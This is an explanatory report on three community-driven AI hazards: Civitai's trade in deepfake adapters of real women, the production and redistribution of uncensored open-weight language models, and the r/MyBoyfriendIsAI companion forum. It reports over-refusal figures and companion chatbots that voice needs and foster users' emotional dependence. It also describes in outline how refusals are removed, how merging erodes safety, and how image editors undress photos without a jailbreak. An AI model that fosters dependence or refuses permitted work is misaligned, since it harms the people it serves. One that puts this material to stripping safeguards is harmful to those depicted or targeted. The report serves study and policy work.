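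Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. A language model sorted them by subject, and one person checked those that seemed to involve real people. They found 323 requests for deepfakes, about 7% of the total, of which 289 (89%) were for deepfakes of women. The most active fifth of deepfake requesters posted 56% of these requests.

The researchers classed only 24 of the 323 requests as sexually explicit, relying mainly on the sample pictures attached to each. But someone who downloads an adapter made from ordinary photographs can still use it to produce sexual pictures. Across all kinds of bounties, most asked for adapters, so a requester who paid once got a tool that anyone could reuse if the maker published it.

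There were about a hundred times as many adapters of real people as bounties requesting them, so bounties alone can't explain the supply. A typical bounty also paid only five or six dollars. Hawkins and colleagues found that all the "Celebrity" models together had earned about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents each. Some makers earned more elsewhere, but most must have had a reason other than money to keep making models.

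Recognition is the most likely reason that people kept making these adapters. Civitai ran what Wagner and Cetinic call a "celebrity-creator leaderboard", which ranked the people who made them. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research that found makers of abusive content often became more prominent on the site. Each new upload could improve a maker's rank, so once other people had covered the best-known actresses, someone who wanted to climb the leaderboard had a reason to try lesser-known women. Bounties showed makers what people wanted, tags helped people find the adapters, and download counts showed makers that they had an audience. Someone using the same software alone would have had none of these incentives to keep making adapters.

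None of the studies tested what would have happened without these rewards, but events in August 2024 give a rough idea of how much the paid requests mattered. Civitai banned bounties involving real people that month, though Ghosh and colleagues found that some still appeared afterwards. Flux, a better base model, came out the same month. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December. The release of Flux seems to have outweighed any effect of the ban.

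Until 2025, Civitai's main rule on real people dealt with what visitors could see. Makers could not post sexual or suggestive pictures of a real person, but they could post an adapter of that person with a harmless sample image. Hawkins and colleagues contrast this with the rule against photorealistic models of children, which Civitai enforced much more firmly. They found no such models on the site, and the company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse images, so moderation could work where the company chose to apply it.

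### Lawful work on the site

About 85% of the adapters on Civitai were not of real people. Three in ten models had the tag "anime". Three in ten bounties asked for fictional characters, and others asked for art styles, scenery, logos and T-shirt designs. Image models also have established uses in animation, architecture, teaching and advertising, and adapters let artists fit a general model to a particular job without paying to train their own. *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), Stable Diffusion's licence, anticipates this sort of work and begins with the prospect that such models will change how artists create.

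Some of this may be unlawful, because many characters belong to film studios or publishers. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) counted 23,947 models on eight sites whose makers advertised them for uses that at least one site's rules forbid or restrict. About 38% were classed as copyright and trademark infringement. The total is a poor measure of abuse because this category includes fans' tools for drawing cartoon heroes, which are a different matter from tools for making fake nudes of real people.

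Some adapters of real people also have a defensible purpose. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* mentions two of Vladimir Putin, which people might use for satire. The people shown in others may have consented, but Civitai had no good way to check. Ghosh and colleagues describe one bounty in which other users questioned the ethics of the request. The requester replied that the woman in the pictures was his wife, a claim she had no means of confirming.

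### Payment companies and the 2025 rules

Civitai banned the trade when it was about to lose the ability to take card payments. Journalists and academics had by then documented the trade for well over a year.

In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped makers from earning money with content showing real people and made that content harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the changes to pressure from payment companies. The site still lost its card processor in May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, and announced that users would be unable to buy Buzz, its virtual currency, by card from 23 May.

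The day before that deadline, Civitai banned all models and pictures of real people. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the company had to finish within the week. It also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a new American law on intimate images published without consent. The laws probably mattered, but the payment talks better explain the timing. The ban was broader than needed to stop sexual fakes, since it also covered fan art of Indiana Jones if he looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent so that some of these models could return.

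Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media. That is more than the roughly 34,000 counted in the two studies a few months earlier, perhaps because uploads continued and the ban covered more models than the old tags did.

In July a rival site, Tensor.Art, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models, again because of payment companies, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) reports. At the end of that month, almost three years after people began downloading Stable Diffusion, Stability AI prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site's own image generator would stop offering Stability AI's core models.

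### Where the models went next

Users had started saving models before the ban. They organised on Discord in May, and 404 Media reports that by July they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, under names that gave no hint of what they were. A separate archive site identified each file, so people could search the collection. Rebuilding it took a group, and hundreds of members were still looking for missing models and sharing them.

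Hugging Face was slow to act. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of the models the reporters had sent it but left others, and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. Hawkins and colleagues thought Hugging Face's rules forbade models of people who had not consented, while 404 Media found no rule that explicitly did. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that developers are responsible for creating models, but that the sites distributing them are mainly responsible for how easily people can get them.

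Two later studies measured how well the copying had worked. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan, found that 98.7% of the sexual image models people shared there came through a single archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the models on that site at least once, yet people could still download them. Wang and colleagues, with data up to May 2026, found that 997 (12%) of 8,318 models in the archive they examined had gone from Civitai but remained available. This lower figure does not contradict the first, because their sample was much broader and included models that Civitai still allowed. The sample contained few models of real people, possibly because the researchers searched for words such as "nudify", which would miss a model named only after an actress.

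The ban still had some effect. The 5,000 models on Hugging Face were at most a tenth of those that Civitai had deleted, although people may have stored others elsewhere. Newcomers could no longer find a likeness by browsing a large, popular website. Medeiros and colleagues found only a brief rise in the sharing of tools and files on 4chan, about two months after the ban, and think some of the trade may have moved there. The trade overall became smaller and less visible, and probably more concentrated among committed users.

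### Image editors on Hugging Face in 2026

Newer models make some of this trade unnecessary. An image-editing model takes a photograph and a written instruction and returns an altered picture, so a user does not need an adapter or someone to make one.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, tested such models for the research organisation AI Forensics. They chose the models behind the most prominent image-editing "Spaces", free demonstrations on Hugging Face that run in a web browser. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked it to undress the person, without attempting a jailbreak. Seven of the nine models complied. The researchers also used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces that produce pictures or video, and found that only 3% checked the output and none checked the request.

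To find out what people wanted from these tools, researchers set up editing Spaces whose descriptions did not suggest sexual content. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests. An AI model classified 73% as sexual, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% involved a minor.

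Those percentages may be somewhat high, because users who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again. The researchers also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. But recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of the requests, whereas Civitai's adapters had mostly depicted people with some public following. An editing model can work from a single photograph of a private person, such as a classmate.

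This is closer to an ordinary hazard than a community hazard, although groups add to it by helping people choose a tool. Bouchaud and Semenzin found posts on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face.

Han (2026), in *Open Models, Open Risks*, tested publicly available image models and found that some with harmless descriptions also produced unsafe pictures, so checking descriptions is not enough to find the dangerous models. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make intimate images without consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban is planned to start on 2 December.

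## People who alter, merge and redistribute open-weight language models

Volunteers also alter open-weight language models and share the results, mostly on Hugging Face. Some make uncensored models by removing most of a model's refusals, which anyone who has the weights can do. Others merge these models with different ones, or compress them to run on a home computer. Few of these volunteers seem to coordinate, but together they keep thousands of uncensored models available, and neither the original developer nor any single uploader can withdraw them.

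### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models for researchers. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) says the company tried to prevent misuse by using a noncommercial licence and deciding each access request separately. It also says that smaller models were easier to fine-tune for particular products.

Someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests for access, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The weights were shared through a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another's computers, so there was no central copy for Meta to delete.

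People had altered open language models before the leak. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced the oldest models in their collection to March 2022. One group had made one of these by altering another group's model. The activity grew quickly after the leak. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new uncensored models on Hugging Face in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025.

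LLaMA had few refusals to remove, because Meta had not trained it with human feedback. For example, it would write a message pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Early altered versions added abilities instead. Researchers at Stanford turned LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca but soon withdrew it, partly because it gave false answers. People had more reason to remove refusals from July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 with a chat version trained for safety.

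### What Meta and OpenAI wrote about altered copies

Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card* names researchers as the intended users and warns that the model could produce false, biased or offensive text. It asks anyone building a product on the model to evaluate the risks first. It doesn't mention people who might alter the model and pass it on, or what would happen if the weights leaked. Someone later converted the smallest LLaMA model to a more convenient format and posted it on Hugging Face with Meta's card attached, so people downloading this unofficial copy could read that Meta had intended the model for researchers.

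U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained about this gap in a 2023 letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They wrote that the weights had spread "regrettably, but predictably", and that Meta appeared not to have considered the ethics of a public release in either the model card or the paper. They asked how Meta had assessed the chance that LLaMA would reach people it had not approved. Experts who spoke to VentureBeat saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI, although the senators had also praised open models for helping outsiders find and fix faults.

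The senators were right that Meta could have predicted the leak. Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked the year before, and people were already altering language models. Ontological uncertainty is therefore a poor excuse for omitting altered copies from the model card, though it may be a better excuse for omitting large-scale redistributors, who became important later.

Meta encouraged people to alter Llama 2. Its *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) states that fine-tuning "introduces additional layers of safety mitigations" and gives examples such as summarising documents and sorting customer reviews. The guide addresses companies building products, which have a reason to make a chatbot safer. The licence forbade certain uses, and Meta set up an email address for reporting violations. The later *Responsible Use Guide* for Llama 3.1 told developers that they could customise the default safety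 settings.

Meta's tests of Llama 2 also concerned the model as released. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how more than 350 people tried to make it misbehave, with tricks such as misspelled requests, invented scenarios and long conversations. In a statement to the British government later that year, Meta grouped the risks it had considered into crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice, all of which a person might ask a chatbot about.

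OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that attackers could fine-tune the models to remove refusals, and that OpenAI could not then revoke access. OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might and tested whether the resulting versions gave serious help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. It concluded that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. It also found that existing open models nearly matched the fine-tuned version on most of the biological tests.

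This was a big improvement on the LLaMA card, because OpenAI tested an altered model. But it still designed the tests around one skilled attacker. The results could be used to estimate the worst thing such a person might build, but the tests were not meant to estimate how many copies hobbyists would make or how long those copies would remain available.

### How many uncensored models there are

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count of these copies. Eight researchers at the company studied files posted to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. They searched with 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything posted by 15 prolific producers. They found 17,727 repositories (pages where users post a model or dataset) and had GPT-5 classify them. It rejected about 30% as irrelevant and sorted the other 12,360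 by type as follows.

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets classed as malicious | 178 |

An "original" here is a model whose maker deliberately changed its safety behaviour, rather than repackaged someone else's work. The researchers did not check GPT-5's classifications against human judgement, so it is not known how many repositories it misclassified. Some repositories may also contain the same weights as others.

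At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of these posted only one. At least 1,011 accounts redistributed them. The two groups are mostly different people, since only 24% of producers also redistributed models. Redistribution was much more concentrated than production. The three largest redistributors posted 52% of the compressed copies, while the 22 largest producers posted 31% of the originals. The third-largest redistributor claims to belong to the same team as the largest, which would make redistribution slightly more concentrated and give that team about 40% of all the copies.

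Production sped up in November 2025, after a programmer released a tool that automated the removal of refusals. Until then the work had required some knowledge of how language models function. Producers made about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of producers rose from about 640 to 1,055.

The tool explains only part of this rise. People used it to make a little over half of the new originals, but they made roughly 150 a month in other ways, which is still well above the earlier average. Production may have been growing anyway, since an average over 22 months doesn't show growth within that period. About half of the tool's users posted more than one model, compared with roughly three in ten of those who used fine-tuning.

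Producers work with whatever good models are available. In early 2024, only 1% of new uncensored repositories were based on Chinese models. By the second quarter of 2025 the share was 55%, mainly because of Alibaba's Qwen models, and it has stayed near half since. If a single developer stopped publishing weights, it would therefore have little effect on the supply. Producers also prefer small models. About 41% of the repositories contain models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop.

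### Why deleted models remain available

Redistributors mainly compress models by storing each parameter with less precision. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Many home computers can run the smaller version. Compression is unrelated to refusals, and OpenAI compressed its own open-weight models before releasing them.

Compressed copies make it hard to get rid of a model. If Hugging Face deletes an original, an average of 2.4 compressed copies remain (8,164 copies of 3,471 originals), usually under other people's accounts. Closing the largest redistributor's account would still leave 5,259 of the 8,164 copies, and closing the three largest would leave 3,959.

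The number of copies varies widely between models. The most heavily copied producer had 192 originals, and other people had made about 1,800 copies of them, more than nine per original. Other producers' originals averaged fewer than two copies each, and some probably had none, so deleting those originals would take the models offline. Closing a large account could also remove every compressed copy of some models, but the originals would still be online and another volunteer could compress them again.

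The second-largest redistributor, which had posted 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since the researchers collected their data. 10a Labs asserts that the redistributor's work survives in copies elsewhere, but doesn't report counting them after the disappearance.

Other websites hold copies too. Lin and colleagues searched five smaller hosting sites for the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face and found a third of them. Smaller sites often copy models from Hugging Face to attract users. Neither study could count the files that people keep on their own computers.

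Producers and redistributors together preserve uncensored models much as a deliberate backup system would, even if none of them wants the models to be permanent. A producer may want a chatbot that will write a violent scene for a novel, and post it in case other writers find it useful. The largest redistributor takes requests in public, where people have started about 3,000 discussions, and may compress a model simply as a favour to someone with a cheap computer. The third-largest has converted more than 26,000 models of all sorts, of which uncensored ones are a small part.

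The persistence of altered models is a community hazard because it depends on people sharing their work. If the same people had worked alone, each would have had to alter and compress a model, and deleting a published model would have stopped newcomers from getting it. The automated tool has weakened this contrast by letting one person do more of the work without help, but most people still seem to use what others have packaged. On the code-sharing site GitHub, new applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before the tool appeared, and 10a Labs links it to Ollama, a service that makes ready-made models very easy to install. Of these applications, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face.

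Businesses also use this network. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known hobbyist, and volunteers then made 73 repackaged copies of it. Any action against the large redistributors would therefore affect both companies and hobbyists.

### Why tests of the original don't cover its descendants

Developers test a particular set of weights, and their results no longer apply once somebody changes those weights. Meta, for instance, reduced the number of successful attacks each tester found per hour on its smallest Llama 2 chat model from 1.8 to 0.45, but that result applies only to the weights it tested. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to samples of altered models and to the models they came from. The fine-tuned uncensored models answered 78% of the requests, while their parents answered 21%. Compressed copies answered 68%, close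 to their parents' 72%. The researchers sampled only about a dozen altered models for each method and counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, but the gap for fine-tuned models is too large for these limitations to explain.

Changes in how often a model refuses are easy to test for, but altering a model can also change unrelated behaviour. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two open models, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, with uncensored versions by a single producer. "Abliteration" is a hobbyist term for removing refusals. Each of the four models played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether shares in 60 Polish companies would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. Each model made every prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused, so fewer refusals could not explain any difference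 in the predictions.

Given the same evidence, the uncensored models predicted a price rise more often than the originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. This was the main effect Fafuła had predicted in writing beforehand, and it appeared in 16 of the 18 weeks for each model. The uncensored models also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own decisions. They were no better at predicting prices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the uncensored Qwen rated its own confidence 0.109 higher than the original did, while Gemma's rating fell by 0.008. Gemma's average barely changed, though Fafuła emphasises that the two models moved in opposite directions.

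The study covers one producer's models on one task in one language, during a period when the market mostly rose. Optimism about Polish shares may not carry over to medical advice or other subjects. Still, the study is good evidence that an uncensored model can differ from the original in more than its lack of refusals.

Fafuła also found that the uncensored Gemma came with an outdated copy of the file that formats instructions for the model. This fault, unrelated to the missing refusals, garbled the instructions. Fafuła discarded the first results and repeated the test with the correct file. An earlier trial had gone wrong because the two versions of a model had been compressed with different programs. An ordinary user who gets strange answers is unlikely to trace them to a mistake by one of the several strangers who handled the model.

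Merging makes a model's ancestry harder to trace. Lin and colleagues found 744 uncensored models made by merging, including one that combined six models in three stages. A merged model usually answers harmful requests at a rate between those of its parents. In one example, the parents answered 85% and 47% of harmful requests, and the merged model answered 58%. Hammoud and colleagues (2024), cited in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026), found that adding one unsafe model could make the merged model unsafe even when the others were safe.

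Choudhary and colleagues showed that merging can damage safety even when both original models are meant to be safe. They trained one copy of a small Gemma model to grade how harmful medical questions were on a four-point scale, and another copy to refuse jailbreaks. The first graded 77% of questions correctly, and the second refused 88% of attacks. When the researchers merged the two using four standard methods, the merged models still refused 81% to 85% of attacks, but none graded more than 12.9% of questions correctly, which is worse than guessing.

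The likely reason is that training for refusal had changed the parameters four to five times as much as training for grading. If one parent's training raised a parameter by 1 and the other's lowered it by 5, averaging the two leaves it 2 below its starting value, in the direction of the larger change. The refusal model had also learned from far more examples. When the researchers trained both models on equal amounts of data, three of the four methods still failed to preserve the grading. The fourth preserved a little of it, but the merged model then refused only 29% of attacks.

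The exact numbers come from one pair of very small models and may not apply to larger ones, but the practical problem probably does. Someone who tests only whether a merged model refuses jailbreaks could conclude that it is safe and miss that it can no longer distinguish a mildly risky question from a dangerous one.

Merging can also make models safer. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes ways to restore safety lost in fine-tuning by merging models. It recommends testing each merged model afresh, including with deliberate attacks.

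*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that merging a chat model with the base model it came from, a common type of merge, adds no risk, even though the base model has had no safety training. In its experiments, merging made the models less safe on a test of toxic language but hardly changed their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge. Its reasoning is that the base models were already public, so anyone who wanted an unsafe model could have had one.

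That argument is convincing when the user is a determined attacker who knows how to use a base model. It is less convincing when someone downloads a merged chatbot and assumes it kept the chat model's safeguards, and it doesn't cover merges with models that third parties have trained on harmful material. It resembles OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open models. Every developer can use the same argument in turn, and a long series of releases adds a lot even though each one may add little to what is already available.

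### Uncensored models in crime

Lin and colleagues wanted to find which uncensored models criminals use. Running every model on Hugging Face would have taken too long, so they mapped how models and datasets descended from one another. They then trained a program on examples they had already labelled to infer which models were uncensored. It classified 11,598 of 17,104 candidates as uncensored, and the researchers confirmed this for all 84 that they checked.

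However, they used the word broadly and counted base models that were never trained to refuse requests. The most popular of these, an ordinary model from the French company Mistral AI, had almost 20 million downloads, which is very weak evidence of demand for uncensored models. The total is also not comparable with 10a Labs' figure, although both studies found that most of the repositories were compressed copies.

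The researchers linked uncensored models to 52 websites. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some offered more than one service. Nearly half the sites used a model commercially in breach of its licence, which suggests that licences like Meta's are weak protection. The researchers also found 32 posts about uncensored models on three criminal forums. Twenty of the posts advertised applications, and in the rest, experienced users taught beginners how to set up their own substitutes for the criminal chatbots on sale.

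One of the websites, Muah.AI, shows how several parties can contribute to a harmful service. It offers erotic role-play and has more than 14,000 active users, according to figures on its Discord server. Journalists reported that it had hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse. The company banned these and began removing them, but some users disguised new ones by describing the child as an adult playing a part. Muah.AI had renamed two of its models, which were compressed copies of uncensored models. For one of them, Mistral AI made the original, a hobbyist produced the uncensored version and a redistributor compressed it, and all three could have done so without knowing about Muah.AI.

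The two studies differ on how many applications are harmful. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues found 229, and judged only 14 (6%) malicious and most of the rest harmless. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling, which is lawful in many cases.

The difference comes partly from the categories. 10a Labs classed all of the other 75% as "ambiguous", meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Its malicious category covered tools for hacking, fraud and malware, and anything that specifically exploited the lack of refusals. It also relied on an AI classifier, while Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read the instructions and code. The 25% is best read as a rough estimate of the share of applications that advertise a harmful purpose.

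### Research, fiction and privacy

People who defend uncensored models say that ordinary ones refuse too much, and there is some evidence for this. When Choudhary and colleagues trained their small model to resist jailbreaks, the share of harmless requests it refused also rose from 7% to about a quarter. A novelist writing about a murder or a nurse asking about overdoses can easily run into such refusals. So can security staff, who need to understand attacks to stop them. Of the applications that 10a Labs found, 16% were cybersecurity tools, and a company testing its own network may use the same code as a thief.

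Researchers also need altered models. Fafuła needed a public supply of models with their refusals removed to measure the side effects of removing them. More generally, New America's *Responsible Use* argues that much of the innovation in AI will come from people who combine open code with uses of their own.

Privacy is a weaker defence of uncensored models, because an ordinary open-weight model offers the same privacy with its refusals intact. Someone who runs either kind at home does not have to send medical or personal questions to a company, and OpenAI mentions privacy as a reason that open models could be useful in health care. Redistributors deserve some credit for this privacy, because they also make ordinary models usable on cheap computers.

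Neither study measured how much harm uncensored models cause. A repository can sit unused, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) in total, or about seven each. An application advertised as able to write malware may write malware that doesn't work. Someone who commits fraud with an uncensored model might have managed it with a jailbroken chatbot or without AI. When the senators wrote to Meta three months after the LLaMA leak, the misuse of LLaMA they cited was people automating their conversations on the dating app Tinder.

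The counts could also lead readers to underestimate the harm. Both studies left out private repositories and models that people pass directly to one another, and a model running on a home computer leaves no record that its developer can read. To measure the harm, investigators would have to start from actual crimes and find out which models the offenders had used.

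## People who take a chatbot as a partner: the Reddit group r/MyBoyfriendIsAI

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the risk that people will become attached to a chatbot, which can happen without a jailbreak or an altered model. Under "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance", OpenAI reported that some early testers used language suggesting a shared bond with GPT-4o, such as "This is our last day together." It wrote that these cases "appear benign" but called for research over longer periods and with more varied users.

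OpenAI also wrote in the passage that people who socialise with a chatbot might need less human company, which could help lonely users but harm healthy relationships. They might carry habits over into conversations with people, such as interrupting, which GPT-4o allows at any time. A chatbot that remembers personal details could make users dependent on it. All these effects begin with one person talking to one model. OpenAI didn't mention groups of users, who might compare their relationships with the model or help one another maintain them.

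r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people in relationships with chatbots, opened in December 2024, four months after OpenAI published the card. A team based mainly at MIT, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, put its membership at more than 27,000 and studied its most popular posts. Much of what these members describe could happen to anyone who talks to a chatbot every night, so it is hard to work out what the group adds.

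### Companion forums before GPT-4o

OpenAI could not have named r/MyBoyfriendIsAI in its August 2024 system card, but similar forums already existed. People had been posting on a Reddit forum about Replika, an app designed as a companion, since 2017. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 2022 study by Laestadius and colleagues found patterns of emotional dependence in 582 posts about mental health from the Replika forum. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) also cites the study. Not knowing which communities would form is therefore a poor excuse for leaving groups of companion users out of the card.

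A large group forming around a general assistant would have been harder to predict. Of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, 36.7% mentioned ChatGPT or another OpenAI system as the companion, while 2.6% mentioned Character.AI and 1.6% Replika. Many people therefore formed relationships with a product that OpenAI had not designed for romance. There had been hints of this in the language of OpenAI's own testers. The figures don't show which product people most often take as a partner, because Character.AI and Replika users have their own forums.

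### The MIT study

Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025, because Reddit's programming interface did not give them the complete archive. They used software to convert each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped similar posts into six themes. The largest theme was pictures of members with their companions (19.85% of posts), followed by relationships with ChatGPT in particular (18.33%), dating and romance (17.00%), coping with model updates and loss (16.73%), introductions of a partner (16.47%) and support among members (11.62%).

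The researchers then built 19 classifiers, each of which used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to answer a set question about every post, such as which harms the writer described. As a check, they repeated the work with a second model, GPT-5-nano. The two sets of answers agreed only moderately. Where a question allowed several answers, both models chose about half of the answers that either chose. The percentages below are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest.

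| What the post reports | Share of all 1,506 posts |
|---|---|
| Clear net benefit | 25.4% |
| Clear net harm | 3.0% |
| A mixture of benefit and harm | 2.4% |
| Less loneliness | 12.2% |
| Better mental health | 6.2% |
| Emotional dependence or addiction | 9.5% |
| Confusion about what is real | 4.6% |
| Avoiding relationships with people | 4.3% |
| Damaged relations with family or friends | 2.1% |
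| Suicidal thoughts | 1.7% |
| No harm mentioned | 71.0% |

A post can count in several rows. More than three times as many posts described dependence as described net harm, so some members apparently consider themselves both dependent and better off. One described panicking at the thought of losing a companion and added, "Some might call this emotional dependency (maybe it is), but I don't care." The 71.0% includes posts that had no reason to discuss harm, such as a holiday picture. Similarly, the study's 72.1% figure for single members includes everyone who did not mention a human partner.

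Only about one post in six explained how the relationship began. Of all posts, 10.2% described an unplanned start, most often while using the chatbot for work or another task. One member, for example, began with creative projects and poetry. Another 6.5% of posts described a deliberate search for a companion, emotional support or something similar. Members' introductions tend to stress that they never went looking for an AI partner and are not lonely, and newcomers who have read dozens of these introductions may tell their own stories the same way.

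### Why popular posts cannot give rates

People who post on the forum differ from other chatbot users in that they have formed an attachment to a chatbot, found the group, decided to write about that attachment, and not left in disappointment. Other members then vote on their posts, and the researchers could collect only the highest-ranked ones. The moderators also welcome positive accounts of relationships with AI.

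The ratio of benefit to harm among top posts is weak evidence of how many users benefit, because it depends on who posts and how members vote. In an invented example, chatbots help 1,000 members and harm another 1,000. Half of those they help write a post, but only a quarter of those they harm do so, because the others feel ashamed or have left. If members vote 40% of the happy posts and 10% of the unhappy ones into the top ranks, researchers would collect 200 posts about benefit and 25 about harm, a ratio of eight to one. The MIT study found a ratio of net benefit to net harm of about eight and a half to one. The bias could also run the other way, since a desperate post may attract many votes.

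Other studies of companion forums found less focus on romance. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used several language models to classify 5,504 posts from eight communities. Only 45% were about the writer's own relationship with a chatbot, even though the search terms favoured posts about relationships and attachment.

In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) strictly filtered almost 1.4 million posts to find 3,383 in which people described their own romantic or sexual relationship with an AI companion. The posts date from 2017 to 2025. After the researchers set aside 91 posts that formed no clear theme, 31% of the rest dealt mainly with technical problems and 26% with the companies' rules, such as filters on sexual content. Another 20% concerned disturbing or unwanted behaviour by the chatbot, and 17% concerned the users' own behaviour and its consequences, including addiction.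 The remaining 6% were mainly expressions of love and contentment.

This is compatible with the MIT study because the two describe different communities. Five forums devoted to Replika and Character.AI supplied 93.6% of the posts that Chang and colleagues analysed, and people go to such forums partly to complain about the app. The odds that a post was mainly affectionate fell by about 30% a year, while the odds that it was about company rules rose by about 36%. However, nine in ten users posted only once, so the trend shows that the conversation changed, but not whether individual users became less happy or more dependent.

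### What a chatbot can do without a group

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined people's private conversations with their chatbot companions and found that some came to depend on the chatbot for advice after repeatedly confiding in it and receiving support. One participant told her chatbot that it had helped keep her alive, and later apologised to it for not spending enough time with it.

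The chatbot's replies can add to this. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions often expressed needs, which made users feel responsible for them. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him. None of this requires contact between users, so it is an ordinary hazard.

Companions don't seem to be addictive for everyone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. But people assigned to chat may differ from those who fall in love with a chatbot, and the trial didn't test the effects of belonging to a group. The overview also describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom volunteered that it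 had stopped them from thinking about suicide.

### What members give one another

Members most often seek approval from the group. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that 28.5% of posts asked for validation of a relationship, 18.6% offered support to others, and 1.9% warned about risks. Many members hide their relationship from family and colleagues, and describe great relief at finding people who don't think they are mad. The danger is that someone in trouble gets only reassurance. One member who used a companion to prevent self-harm admitted to perhaps "seeking the echo chamber", but had nowhere else to talk about it.

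The classifiers were applied only to posts, not to replies, where people are more likely to give warnings. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) also examined replies. They studied 5,370 posts from eleven Reddit forums, including four about AI companions and others about mental health or religion, but not r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Users both defended reliance on chatbots and argued against it. One told people who felt embarrassed about a companion that society was at fault, but also warned against using it as an escape. Another told a heavy user that AI can be addictive and mentioned having started a forum for people with that problem. Others said that Character.AI was for entertainment and should not replace therapy. Huang and colleagues did not count how often each response occurred or follow what users did next. Approval seems to help with shame and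 isolation, but its effect on dependence is unclear.

Shared images and rituals make the relationships more like human ones. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI post couple portraits in weekly threads, celebrate anniversaries, hold weddings in role-play and wear real rings. One member wasn't sure why she had started wearing a ring for a companion, but thought it might have been because people were discussing rings that day. She then bought a ring for a second companion and held a wedding. She did not say where the discussion took place, so this is weak evidence that the group gave her the idea. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), users said they compared their relationships with those they saw on forums, though these comparisons influenced them to varying degrees. A ring or a picture is harmless in itself. It might strengthen an unhealthy attachment or simply be fun, and the evidence does not clearly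 show whether it helps or harms.

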